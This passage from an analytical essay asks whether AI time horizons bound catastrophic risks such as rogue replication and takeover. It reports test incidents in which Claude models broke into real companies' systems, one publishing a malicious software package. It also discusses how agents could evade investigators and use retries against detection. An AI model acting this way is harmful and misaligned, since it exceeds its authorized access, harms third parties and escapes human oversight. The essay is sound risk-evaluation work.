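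METR's position is even less definite, because METR never said how far above its 20-hour bound the danger would begin. That bound corresponds to an 80% horizon of perhaps five hours, and Kokotajlo's 2,000 hours is 400 times longer. If horizons doubled every four months, they would take almost three years to grow from five hours to 2,000, and during that time it would be unclear whether the argument still held. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added methods of forecasting coding automation based on revenue and on uplift, which is how much AI speeds up people's work.

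### What would a months-long horizon mean?

Kwa called it "fraught" to speculate about the effects of a horizon of months or years, partly because most human projects of that length, unlike METR's test tasks, are collaborative. Someone on a six-month project asks colleagues for help and has a manager who notices when the work goes wrong. An estimate of the required operation length based on such a project could be too long for an agent that spends no time in meetings, or too short for one that has nobody to catch its mistakes, such as an agent in hiding.

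Kwa also noted that METR has no precise definition of the kinds of task its collection represents, so reasonable people could extend the collection to longer tasks in different ways and get quite different trends. The shape of the trend is also uncertain. Kwa thinks there is a good argument that an AI with fully general abilities would have an infinite horizon, in which case growth must eventually become faster than exponential. There is little data on the parameter that determines how much faster, and in the AI Futures Project's model, changing it alone can move the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

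Tasks of equal length can also differ greatly in difficulty. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, estimates that the 50% horizon on certain easy-to-verify software tasks is around 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks, and considers a factor well over 100 plausible. The author had expected a factor of about four. At a factor of 20, a model with a 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks would have a horizon of 240 hours, or six working weeks, on the easy-to-verify tasks.

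The stages of rogue replication also differ in how easily an agent can check its work. An agent can find out at once whether a new copy runs, and try again if it doesn't. But it can't easily tell whether investigators have noticed it, and may learn of a mistake only when someone shuts down the machines. An hour of evasion is probably much harder than an hour of installation, so adding up the hours for each stage would give a misleading total.

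### Serious harm from short operations

Many serious harms, such as the theft of a company's customer data, fall far short of an AI takeover, and some do not require a long operation.

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and into the AI platform Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behavior. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations. The models were assigned to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models also lacked the monitoring and misuse filters that Anthropic adds on general release.

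Anthropic reported that the models attacked with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and did not find or exploit any complex vulnerabilities. In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the fictional target's name, and obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets before breaking into one company's application, and it stopped after concluding that the target was real. The scanning was repetitive, so it added little to the length of the task.

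The remaining run, by Claude Mythos 5, was more involved. The model published a malicious software package in a public registry because it reasoned that the fictional company's systems would install it. To do this, it needed accounts with outside services, and it ran into several obstacles in opening them. It tried and failed to obtain money by several means, then backtracked and found a free route. Fifteen real systems ran the package. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's infrastructure. The model failed at the money stage of replication, but it showed the ability to change strategy that Kinniment and colleagues had listed.

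Anthropic's account does not give the duration or number of steps of any run, and the "roughly one hour" in it is how long the package stayed online. Nobody has timed a person on the same attacks, so their task length is unknown. Most were probably short, since they used well-known methods against weak defenses, and only the Mythos run clearly involved a long series of dependent steps. The two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the intrusions. The models were following an instruction to break in and mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise, so the incidents are evidence of ability more than of dangerous goals.

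An agent needs even less time when people have already given it access. AISI examined over 1,000 public interfaces that connect agents to financial tools. From December 2024 to July 2025, newly published interfaces increasingly let agents take actions such as transferring assets, not just read and analyze data. An agent with that authority could lose a lot of money in a single step.

### Scale and persistence

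None of these incidents came close to a catastrophe, and a defender of the horizon argument would say this is because the damage could be contained. The registry's own security systems removed the malicious package. Companies can change stolen passwords, and banks can freeze accounts. To disempower a government, an AI system would have to keep succeeding while its opponents responded, which takes long, connected work.

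METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* supports this distinction. METR assessed the agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and concluded that these agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. The agents lacked the means to make such deployments highly robust against security measures, but METR expected robustness to increase substantially within months.

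The reply is more convincing about persistence than about scale. Kinniment and colleagues pointed out that fairly low-tech harms, such as ransomware and blackmail, could become significant if many copies of a model carried them out. Attacking a thousand poorly defended targets is mostly a short task done a thousand times, so wide damage does not necessarily require long tasks. A wave of attacks is easier to notice than a single one, but this protects people only if defenders respond before most of the damage is done.

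A self-spreading computer program or a contagious disease can keep doing damage after its maker stops working, so the operation only has to last until its release. The work before release might still be long, and for a disease much of it would take place in a laboratory, where a time horizon measured on software tasks may say little about how well an AI would perform. Nobody has established a minimum length that holds for every route to catastrophe, including these.

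## Does a horizon measured on software hold in other domains?

The horizon argument can hold for an operation that needs more than programming, even if a model's horizon differs between domains. If a model is worse at laboratory work than at programming, its software horizon overstates what it could do in a laboratory, so the conclusion that it is too weak still holds. The argument could fail if the model has a much longer horizon in some useful domain than in software, because the limit based on software would then be too low.

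### METR's study of nine benchmarks

Timing people on new tasks is expensive, so METR reused existing tests when it looked at other domains in July 2025. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* covers nine benchmarks that had public scores for many leading models and some indication of how long the tasks take a person. The human times were often rough estimates. For a set of math problems, Thomas Kwa timed himself on 28 questions and got 24 right. For programming puzzles, he used his experience of preparing for job interviews to estimate 8 minutes for an easy puzzle, 20 for a medium one and 40 for a hard one. For computer tasks, METR took the length of recorded demonstrations and increased it because people had failed 28% of the tasks.

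Where a benchmark had scores for individual tasks or levels of difficulty, METR fitted the usual logistic curve, with an allowance for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. Many benchmarks publish only one overall score per model, which is not enough to estimate both the horizon H and the slope b. For these, METR assumed a slope of 0.6, about the average on its own tasks, and searched for the H at which the curve's average predicted score equaled the model's actual score. On METR's own tasks, the estimates from this simpler method were within a factor of two of those from the full method, and usually within 25%. The simpler method is less reliable when the horizon is far from the typical task length.

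| Domain | Tests | 50% horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, math contests, programming | GPQA, MATH, mock AIME, LiveCodeBench, METR's own tasks | 50 to 200+ min | 2–6 months |
| Visual computer use | OSWorld, WebArena | 40–100 times shorter | similar |
| Driving | Tesla's self-driving software | – | about 20 months |
| Questions about videos | Video-MME | not meaningful | – |

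METR's software horizon of about 100 minutes was therefore typical of intellectual work that a model can do in text. Computer use, in which an agent operates websites and desktop programs, was the outlier. Its horizon was about 50 times shorter than software's but was growing about as fast. A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, so at one doubling every four months, computer use was a little under two years behind. At those rates, weakness at computer use would only delay an operation that needed it. Driving was improving much more slowly, so its gap to software was widening. METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

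The computer-use gap may also be easier to close than its size suggests. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of task length adds the same difficulty. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes but climbs steadily outside that range. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The computer-use horizon was about two minutes in 2025. If the same pattern holds for computer use, which nobody has shown, much of the gap lay in the range where difficulty hardly rises.

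METR called each result noisy and noted that the benchmarks favor domains where AI does well. Automatic scoring makes a task easy to test and to train on. The two most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, and the tests covered little of the main skills of either. *BRIDGE* (2026) later estimated task lengths from the performance of models, without timing people. It estimated that the horizon of leading models was about two hours across its benchmarks and doubled roughly every six months. That figure pools the benchmarks, so it doesn't show how much horizons differ between domains.

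### Computer use since 2025

*Cross-domain time horizon*, a preliminary version of METR's study, suggested that computer-use horizons were short because models absorb long material well but act incoherently. A commenter thought poor vision and clumsy use of the mouse were more likely causes. The difference matters because better vision would soon fix clumsy clicking, whereas an incoherent agent would have trouble with any long operation. The OSWorld paper had reported inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of 550 sampled failures. But horizons were also short on WebArena, where agents could read the underlying structure of a web page and relied less on vision.

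Agents have since become much better at using graphical interfaces. OSWorld's tasks take people a median of about two minutes, and in 2025 Epoch AI put the best score at a little over 40%. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and its collaborators, reports that the leading agents scored 79–83% on the original benchmark by June 2026. The paper's new benchmark has 108 tasks with a median length of about 1.6 hours. In one, an agent must file an expense claim by following a written guide, finding the right receipts and bank records, and reacting to an email that arrives partway through.

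The best agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of these tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of the tasks shorter than 45 minutes, and no model in that comparison completed any task longer than 163 minutes. Their 50% horizons on this work must be well under 45 minutes, whereas the older Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours on METR's software tasks. Strict scoring explains part of the difference, because an agent has to meet every checkpoint to complete a task, and tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average. The strongest agents earned around half of the partial credit.

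Most failures on the new tasks happened because agents forgot constraints, overlooked messages that arrived while they worked, or guessed when they should have asked the user, not because they had trouble clicking. Agents spent less than 7% of their effort on noticing and repairing their own mistakes. This supports the first explanation, at least for long tasks, and the same faults would probably hinder an agent trying to evade investigators.

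### Where length does not predict difficulty

A time horizon is meaningful only if longer tasks are harder for the model. METR left a benchmark out of its main analysis if, for more than half the models, doubling a task's length multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28. Video-MME was one such benchmark. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, which is absurd as a measure of ability because a question about a long video often takes no more steps to answer than a question about a short one.

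SWE-Lancer is more troubling because it consists of software work. OpenAI built it from freelance programming jobs with known prices, and a job's price did not significantly predict whether o1, one of its models, would succeed. METR had expected the jobs to require skills similar to those in its own tasks. Kwa wrote in METR's January 2026 note that price should be a decent stand-in for an engineer's hours, and that he still didn't know why it failed to predict success. Perhaps prices track hours poorly, in which case the result doesn't count against the time-horizon method. If prices do track hours, then length predicts success on some software tasks but not on similar ones, and a single software horizon can't describe both.

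Physical work has produced much shorter horizons. Kwa put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at about two minutes for making coffee in the real world, compared with roughly two hours for software. Chess is at the other extreme. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Tamay Besiroglu that chess programs would have had horizons of hours or days in the early 1990s and would have horizons of decades today. His estimate relies on a speculative link between chess ratings and human thinking time, but it illustrates that a long horizon in one domain can mean little for another.

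METR's nine benchmarks included written biology questions but no laboratory work and nothing on persuasion. METR listed ProtocolQA, a test on laboratory procedures, among possible future experiments, but it would measure knowledge of a procedure more than the ability to carry it out. The method may not suit persuasion at all, since a long conversation isn't obviously harder than a short one. To rule out an operation based on persuasion, an evaluator probably needs to measure directly how often the model changes people's minds.

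### The spread within software

The range within software is also large. In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark Epoch AI developed with METR, an agent must rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. The 25 programs include tools for compression, cryptography and bioinformatics. The new version's output must match the original's exactly, including on tests the agent never sees.

Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics program with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI believes that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks, or roughly 80 to 650 working hours. METR's tracker has listed Opus 4.7 among the models without a measured horizon, but the low end of that range is more than six times the horizon of Opus 4.6, and the high end is more than 50 times. Redwood Research's estimate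 that horizons are about 20 times longer on easily checked software tasks falls between those two multiples.

One success does not establish a 50% horizon, and the human time is a judgment-based estimate with a wide range. The agents may also have seen the original programs during training. Epoch AI screened for memorization and found that agents succeeded on some programs that passed the screen and failed on some that showed signs of memorization, so memorization was probably not the main cause of the successes. According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, Opus 4.7 led the benchmark with 56%, and every model failed on the most complex programs. Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, reports that leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30%.

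Agents can work this far beyond their ordinary horizon because they can easily check their work. An agent can compare its program's output with the required output after every change and see at once where it went wrong, so an early mistake need not spoil weeks of later work. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) names two more kinds of work with this advantage, optimization and the discovery of security vulnerabilities. Agents complete projects in these areas that would take experts days or weeks, though METR found them much weaker at strategy and stealth. For the horizon argument, the discovery of vulnerabilities is the worrying one, since an attacker could use it directly.

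### Horizons for cyberattacks

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports a separate horizon for attacking computer systems. In each short, self-contained task, a model has to find and exploit a weakness, for example in a website. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It reports the 80% horizon and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes under these conditions.

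The pace of improvement has increased with each estimate:

- In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon doubled every 8 months.
- In February 2026, it estimated a doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Leaving out any single model changed this only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.
- By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above both trends. AISI could not tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

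AISI calculated that METR's 80% horizon for software had doubled every 4.2 months over a similar period, so horizons in the two domains were growing at nearly the same rate, at least until the two newest models. A separate study by Lyptus Research, with ten professional security experts, found a doubling every 5.7 months since 2024. The study put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about three hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

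This cyber horizon is a quarter of the model's software horizon, but the comparison understates cyber ability because Lyptus allowed two million tokens per task, while METR had given GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million. AISI says its own token cap also understates what models can do. Even with the cap, Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt. Without the cap, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a horizon. AISI's longest task was 12 hours, so these tests can no longer show that a leading model's cyber horizon is short.

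### From single tasks to whole attacks

AISI also runs simulated attacks on complete networks, which it calls cyber ranges. "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a small company network that starts after the attacker has gained a foothold. AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. The table compares the results with METR's software horizons.

| Model | 50% software horizon | Result on the 32-step attack |
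|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | 16 steps on average, never finished |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | beyond reliable measurement | finished 3 of 10 runs |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | – | finished 6 of 10 runs |
| GPT-5.5 | – | finished 3 of 10 runs |

In April 2026, AISI reported results for Opus 4.6 and the first version of Mythos Preview. METR introduced its warning about measurements above 16 hours in the same update that added an early version of Mythos Preview, and the entry for the model's horizon reflects this.

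The software horizons predict these results fairly well. On METR's curve, Opus 4.6 should succeed at about 43% of 20-hour tasks, so its failure to finish is a little worse than expected. A model with a horizon of 16 hours or more should finish roughly half the time, as Mythos Preview did. But the range is only one task, and models often pass or fail a given task consistently, so the agreement could be luck. Another reason for caution is that Mythos Preview's success rate doubled between its two versions, without the release of a new model.

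Skill at short cyber tasks only partly carries over to whole attacks. AISI found that one open-weight model matched Opus 4.6 on the narrow tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on the ranges. Results also differ between kinds of attack. The first version of Mythos Preview could not complete "Cooling Tower", a second range that focuses on industrial equipment, although the newer version finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's model succeeded at 63% of the easy challenges on real software and hardware, 30% of the medium and 39% of the hard, but none in the top category. The model's higher success rate on hard challenges than on medium ones does not match the evaluators' difficulty ranking.

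A harder range followed in December 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into a better-protected company network that had no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, although AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in.

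GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours, but this is the model's running time, so it can't serve as a time horizon. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several reasons for caution: AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders responded, and a mistake in the network's setup gave the models better access than AISI intended. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI nevertheless considers the results "a floor, not a ceiling", partly because the models carried out original security research that AISI hadn't seen from earlier ones. The models might have done better with larger budgets or better scaffolds.

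### Which horizon sets the limit?

Because horizons differ so much across domains, an evaluator has to know how an operation combines those domains. If every stage of an operation has to succeed, its chance of success can't be higher than that of its least likely stage, so one weak domain can hold back the whole operation. METR applied this reasoning to the automation of AI R&D, and expects its date to depend on progress in the last skills that AI masters.

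If an agent can complete a stage in more than one way, its strongest method matters instead. The weak domain is then no obstacle, provided the agent recognizes the better route. Both cases fit into one expression, in which L is the task length of a stage when done by a given method and H is the model's 50% horizon for that kind of work:

limit = the smallest value, over all stages, of [the largest H/L, over all methods for that stage]

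If the ratio is below 1, at least one stage has less than an even chance of success by every available method. The domain with the shortest horizon doesn't always set the limit, because the tasks an operation needs in that domain may be even shorter. For example, a two-minute horizon for physical work doesn't limit an operation whose only physical task is pressing a button.

A hypothetical operation requires ten hours of network intrusion and 30 minutes of work on a website. A model has a horizon of 12 hours for intrusion and programming but 15 minutes for operating websites. The ratio of horizon to task length is 1.2 for the intrusion and 0.5 for the website work, so the website work sets the limit. If the site also accepts commands from a program, and writing that program takes an hour, the ratio for that stage rises to 12. The intrusion then sets the limit for the operation, at 1.2.

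Agents already take detours like this. In *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and programming interfaces, although the tasks were meant to test the use of a screen and mouse. It did worse when some requirements appeared only on the screen, so a detour isn't always available. Claude Mythos 5 also took a detour in the incidents Anthropic reviewed, when it found a free way to open accounts it couldn't pay for.

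Weakness in one domain can support a strong argument that a model is unable to carry out a particular threat. An evaluator has to show that the operation requires work in that domain and that the model's horizon there is too short. The argument might hold for making a pathogen if that required physical laboratory work and the model had no robots or human helpers.

A general limit has to cover different kinds of operation, because a model that can't work in a laboratory might still attack computer networks, where horizons have grown about as fast as on ordinary software. The evaluator would therefore need either a horizon for every domain that offers a complete route to harm, or a weak domain that every route requires. Stealth is a plausible candidate for that weak domain, but only for operations that would fail if someone noticed them early.

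## How often would a model succeed at tasks far beyond its 50% horizon?

A model whose horizon is much shorter than the operation requires still has some chance of completing it, and a catastrophe may need only one success. Premise 4 of the horizon argument therefore depends on how quickly the success rate falls beyond the 50% horizon. Evaluators have very few tasks that long, so they have to extrapolate from a curve fitted mostly to shorter ones. Three plausible curves give very different success rates for such long tasks.

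### Constant hazard

The simplest curve comes from survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last before they fail. It centers on the hazard, the rate of failure at a given point among cases that have not failed yet. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, applied survival analysis to METR's data in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He proposed that the hazard is constant, so an agent that has not yet failed is equally likely to fail in each further minute of task length.

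If the hazard is a constant λ, the success rate S shrinks by λS per minute, which gives S(t) = e^(−λt). Half of the attempts succeed at the 50% horizon H, so λ = ln 2 / H and

S(t) = 2^(−t/H)

The horizon then works like a radioactive half-life, so doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord attributed this to long tasks being chains of subtasks, and to agents rarely recovering once they fail one.

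Under the formula, the 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32 times the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's measured horizons were 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He judged that the curve fitted METR's data about as well as the logistic curve did, with one fewer parameter, but he had not formally compared them and called the result suggestive.

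Human results did not fit the constant-hazard model. METR's baseliners succeeded at about half of the tasks lasting an hour and a half and at more than 20% of those lasting 12 hours. Ord gave 6.25% as the model's prediction for 12 hours, but he calculated it by halving the success rate each time task length doubled. Under his own rule, the rate should be squared at each doubling, which gives 0.4%, so people beat the prediction by much more than he reported. He suggested that people may be better at repairing earlier mistakes, or that the graph may have pooled people of different ability.

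### The Weibull curve and METR's logistic

A Weibull curve allows the hazard to change as a task goes on. The hazard at length t is (k/s)(t/s)^(k−1), where s sets the scale and k the direction. Adding it up from zero to t gives (t/s)^k, so the success rate is

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

The hazard is constant if k = 1, falls with task length if k is below 1, and rises with task length if k is above 1.

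In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted this curve to METR's data and found k below 1 for every model, which persuaded Ord to withdraw his hypothesis. Ord reports in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that k was around 0.6 for most models and 0.37 for people. He says it had changed little as models improved, because progress had lowered the hazard at all lengths. On this view, agents do better than the half-life formula implied on tasks beyond their 50% horizon, and worse on short tasks.

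METR's logistic curve has an even longer tail. It can be rewritten as

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

where β is the slope b from METR's formula divided by ln 2. The odds of success are (H/t)^β, so each doubling of task length multiplies the odds by the same factor, however long the task already is. The other two curves fall faster and faster on that scale. Ord reports that the logistic fitted slightly better than the Weibull in Hamilton's comparison. He still leaned towards the Weibull because he found it more plausible in advance, but he thought the data did not settle the choice.

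### A 20-hour task

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the model in METR's November 2025 assessment, had a 50% horizon of 162 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes. A 20-hour (1,200-minute) task is 7.41 times as long as the 50% horizon.

- Constant hazard: the chance of success is 2^(−7.41) = 0.0059, or 0.6%. This curve uses only the 50% horizon, and it would put the 80% horizon at 52 minutes.
- Weibull: the curve passes through both points if (162/s)^k = ln 2 = 0.693 and (30/s)^k = −ln 0.8 = 0.223. Dividing one by the other gives 5.4^k = 3.11, so k = 0.67. At 1,200 minutes, (t/s)^k is 0.693 × 7.41^0.67 = 2.66, and the chance of success is e^(−2.66), or 7%.
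- Logistic: the odds of success are 4 to 1 at 30 minutes and even at 162, so 5.4^β = 4 and β = 0.82. At 1,200 minutes the odds are 7.41^(−0.82) = 0.193, and the chance is 0.193/1.193, or 16%.

If S is the chance for one attempt, ten independent attempts bring at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − S)^10.

| Curve | Chance at 20 hours | At least one success in ten | Length at which the chance falls to 1% |
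|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 0.6% | 6% | 18 hours |
| Weibull | 7% | 51% | 45 hours |
| Logistic | 16% | 83% | about 720 hours |

The last column affects premise 2, which depends on the horizon being "well below" the required length. Under constant hazard, the chance of success is below 1% for an operation seven times as long as the horizon. Under the logistic, the operation must be nearly 270 times as long for the chance to fall that low, which here means more than four working months. The chance falls to one in a thousand at 27 hours, 83 hours and about 12,000 hours (six working years) under the three curves respectively.

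The danger would also begin earlier under some curves than others. If horizons double every four months and the curves keep their shape, developers' models would reach a 1% chance of succeeding at a given operation well before they reached a 50% chance. The gap would be about 11 months under constant hazard, 16 months under the Weibull and 32 months under the logistic.

Errors in the measured horizons also affect these estimates. If both horizons are at the lower ends of METR's 95% intervals (75 and 9 minutes), the chances of success on a 20-hour task are 0.0015%, 5% and 14%, in the order of the table. If both are at the upper ends (350 and 80 minutes), the chances are 9%, 17% and 24%.

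### Ten failures in ten attempts

A little direct evidence comes from METR, which recorded ten failed attempts at two software projects estimated to take 20 hours or more. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max made only four of these attempts, and an early version of the model made the other six.

If the attempts were independent, the chance of ten failures was 94% under constant hazard, 49% under the Weibull and 17% under the logistic. The result favors the steeper curves but does not rule out the logistic. With no success in ten attempts, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 26%. If the projects really take 40 hours each, the logistic gives a 10% chance of success per attempt and a 36% chance of ten failures.

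Repeated attempts at the same project are probably not independent. If an agent either always succeeds or always fails at a given project, METR's ten attempts amount to only two observations, and the upper limit on the success rate rises to 78%. The chance of failing at both projects would then be 70% even on the logistic curve, so the ten failures are compatible with all three curves.

### Does the risk of failure fall during a task?

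Hamilton's curve could mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task, but it can also arise when agents show no such improvement. If agents do improve in this way, the horizon argument is weaker, because an agent that had survived the early stages of a long operation would have a good chance of finishing it.

Suppose that an agent's half-life is one hour on half of all tasks and ten hours on the other half, and that its hazard is constant on each task. On very short tasks, the measured hazard is the average of the two rates. On ten-hour tasks, the agent hardly ever succeeds at the harder half, so nearly all its successes come from the easier half, and the measured hazard is less than a fifth of that average. The pooled curve shows a falling hazard even though the hazard on each task stays the same. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

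Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that any logistic curve with β of at most 1 can come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard. If the hazard within each task follows a Weibull shape, any k of β or more can produce the curve, including a k above 1, where the hazard rises. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's β of 0.82 is therefore compatible with a falling, constant or rising hazard within tasks. A single Weibull curve fitted across tasks also can't show how the hazard changes within them. When Zhao simulated tasks of varying difficulty with a constant hazard, that fit gave a k of 0.53, lower than the value of about 0.6 that had changed Ord's mind.

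Running each task several times can separate the two explanations, under some assumptions. Suppose each task has its own difficulty Z, and the chance of success on a task of length t is exp(−Z(t/s)^k). The chance that two independent runs both succeed is then exp(−2Z(t/s)^k), which is also the chance of passing once on an equally difficult task that is 2^(1/k) times as long. With a constant hazard (k = 1), passing a one-hour task twice is as likely as passing an equally difficult two-hour task once. An analyst can therefore estimate k from the ratio of the task lengths at which the pass-once and pass-twice curves reach the same success rate.

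Zhao applied this to METR's runs and found no model whose 95% interval clearly indicated a falling hazard. On the older task collection, the intervals for all five leading models indicated a rising hazard. The estimate of k for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was about 4 on the older collection and about 2 on the newer one. The finding of a rising hazard is fragile, because none of the ten leading models on the newer collection clearly showed one when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had been timed on.

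Reading k as a change during a task also requires assuming that a one-hour task behaves like the first hour of a longer one. METR never observes the same task at several lengths, so its data can't be used to test this assumption. A k above 1 could just mean that difficulty for agents increases faster than the time people need. To test the assumption, Zhao suggests stopping the same task at several points and running each version repeatedly. The paper is recent and has one author, who discloses that AI assistants did much of the derivation and coding and takes responsibility for the checking.

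Mixed difficulty supports a general limit on catastrophe hardly any better than a falling hazard rate does, because it implies that some very long tasks are easy for the agent. In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026), Jonas Moss gives one success curve for a typical task of each length and another for the average over all tasks of that length. According to Zhao, the 80% horizon differs by about a factor of ten between the two curves. Beyond the 50% horizon, a few easy tasks can keep the average success rate up even when the agent would almost always fail the typical task. An agent or a malicious user would presumably look for an easy operation rather than choose one at random, so even the average may underestimate their chance of success.

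### Why ten attempts are not ten independent chances

The 83% figure for ten attempts on the logistic curve assumes that the attempts are independent. GPT-5's results suggest they are not, since it passed about a third of tasks near its horizon every time and failed another third every time. If it had a 50% chance on each attempt at the remaining tasks, it would succeed on 50% of first attempts overall. With ten attempts per task, it would succeed at least once on about 67% of tasks, because it would still fail the third that it always fails. If all ten attempts were independent and each had a 50% chance, at least one would succeed 99.9% of the time.

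Other AI systems show the same pattern as GPT-5. Nguyen and Fithian grouped the runs in METR's data by system and task, and found that 83% of the groups were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent. Because extra runs mostly repeat earlier results, their statistical model gives less weight to system-task pairs with many runs. Zhao cites a study by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría in which the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. With the slope from the example above, it would be 7.6 times shorter if runs were independent.

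Some of the agreement might be an artifact, for example if runs launched together hit the same server fault. Zhao compared pairs of runs from the same batch with pairs from different batches and found no clear difference in agreement, but the test could easily have missed a modest one.

Nobody has measured how 20-hour tasks divide into those an agent always, sometimes and never passes. Suppose, for illustration, that the first two groups are still equally common and that the agent has a 50% chance on each attempt at a task in the second. A 16% success rate then means that about 11% of tasks fall into each of these groups, and ten attempts raise the chance of success to about 21%. The Weibull's 7% would rise to about 9%. Retries would add more if the second group instead consisted of many tasks with a small chance of success each.

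Correlation between attempts reduces the benefit of repeating the same plan more than the benefit of trying different plans. If ten operations rely on different skills, failure at one is only weak evidence that the agent will fail at the next, so the figures for independent attempts become more realistic. Changing the model or scaffold between attempts would have a similar effect where different agents fail at different tasks.

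METR's composite agent, whose 10-hour horizon was nearly four times that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, gives a rough idea of how much this could add. METR warned that this horizon overstates ability, since the composite selects the luckiest agent after the fact and may include runs with cheating. It also doubted that anyone could build an agent nearly as good if it had only one attempt per task. But that limit doesn't apply to someone who can run many agents and see which one succeeded.

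### When an agent can try again

Retries help most when the agent can tell that it has failed and the failure doesn't hurt its later chances. An agent looking for any company with weak passwords can try another if the first has strong ones. In the intrusions that Anthropic described in 2026, the two organizations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything, so a failed attempt would probably have done little to hurt the models' later chances.

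A failed attempt can also end the campaign, because defenders notice it or because it uses up something that the agent cannot replace, such as a stolen credential. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds and d the chance that a failed one ends the campaign. The total chance P of eventual success is the chance of succeeding now plus the chance of failing, surviving and succeeding later:

P = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)P, so P = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

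The table applies this to the three success rates for a 20-hour operation, for an agent with unlimited time and independent attempts.

| Chance per attempt | d = 10% | d = 50% | d = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% (constant hazard) | 6% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| 7% (Weibull) | 43% | 13% | 7% |
| 16% (logistic) | 66% | 28% | 16% |

If failures had no consequences, an agent that kept retrying would eventually succeed at any of the three rates. It would have an even chance of at least one success after about 117 attempts under constant hazard, ten under the Weibull and four under the logistic. Retrying would not help, however, if the agent can never do the operation.

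The table suggests that detection matters at least as much as the shape of the curve. If half of failures lead defenders to stop the campaign, even the logistic agent succeeds only 28% of the time. Many copies acting at once could weaken this protection by making their attempts before anyone responds. When an operation is divided into pieces, retrying one piece is also easier than retrying the whole, because the finished pieces don't have to be redone.

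Many failures during rogue replication would make later attempts harder, because a copy that investigators catch may reveal where the others are and how they pay for their servers. A failed takeover attempt might also lead a developer to withdraw every instance of the model. METR's view that agents would need much higher reliability under adversarial conditions makes sense for such operations, but it is less convincing for attacks on many separate targets.

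An agent that wanted to avoid discovery might not attempt a task with a 7% chance of success. That is a reason to expect fewer attempts, but it depends on the agent's goals, and an argument based on inability is meant to hold regardless of those goals.

### Measuring very high and very low success rates

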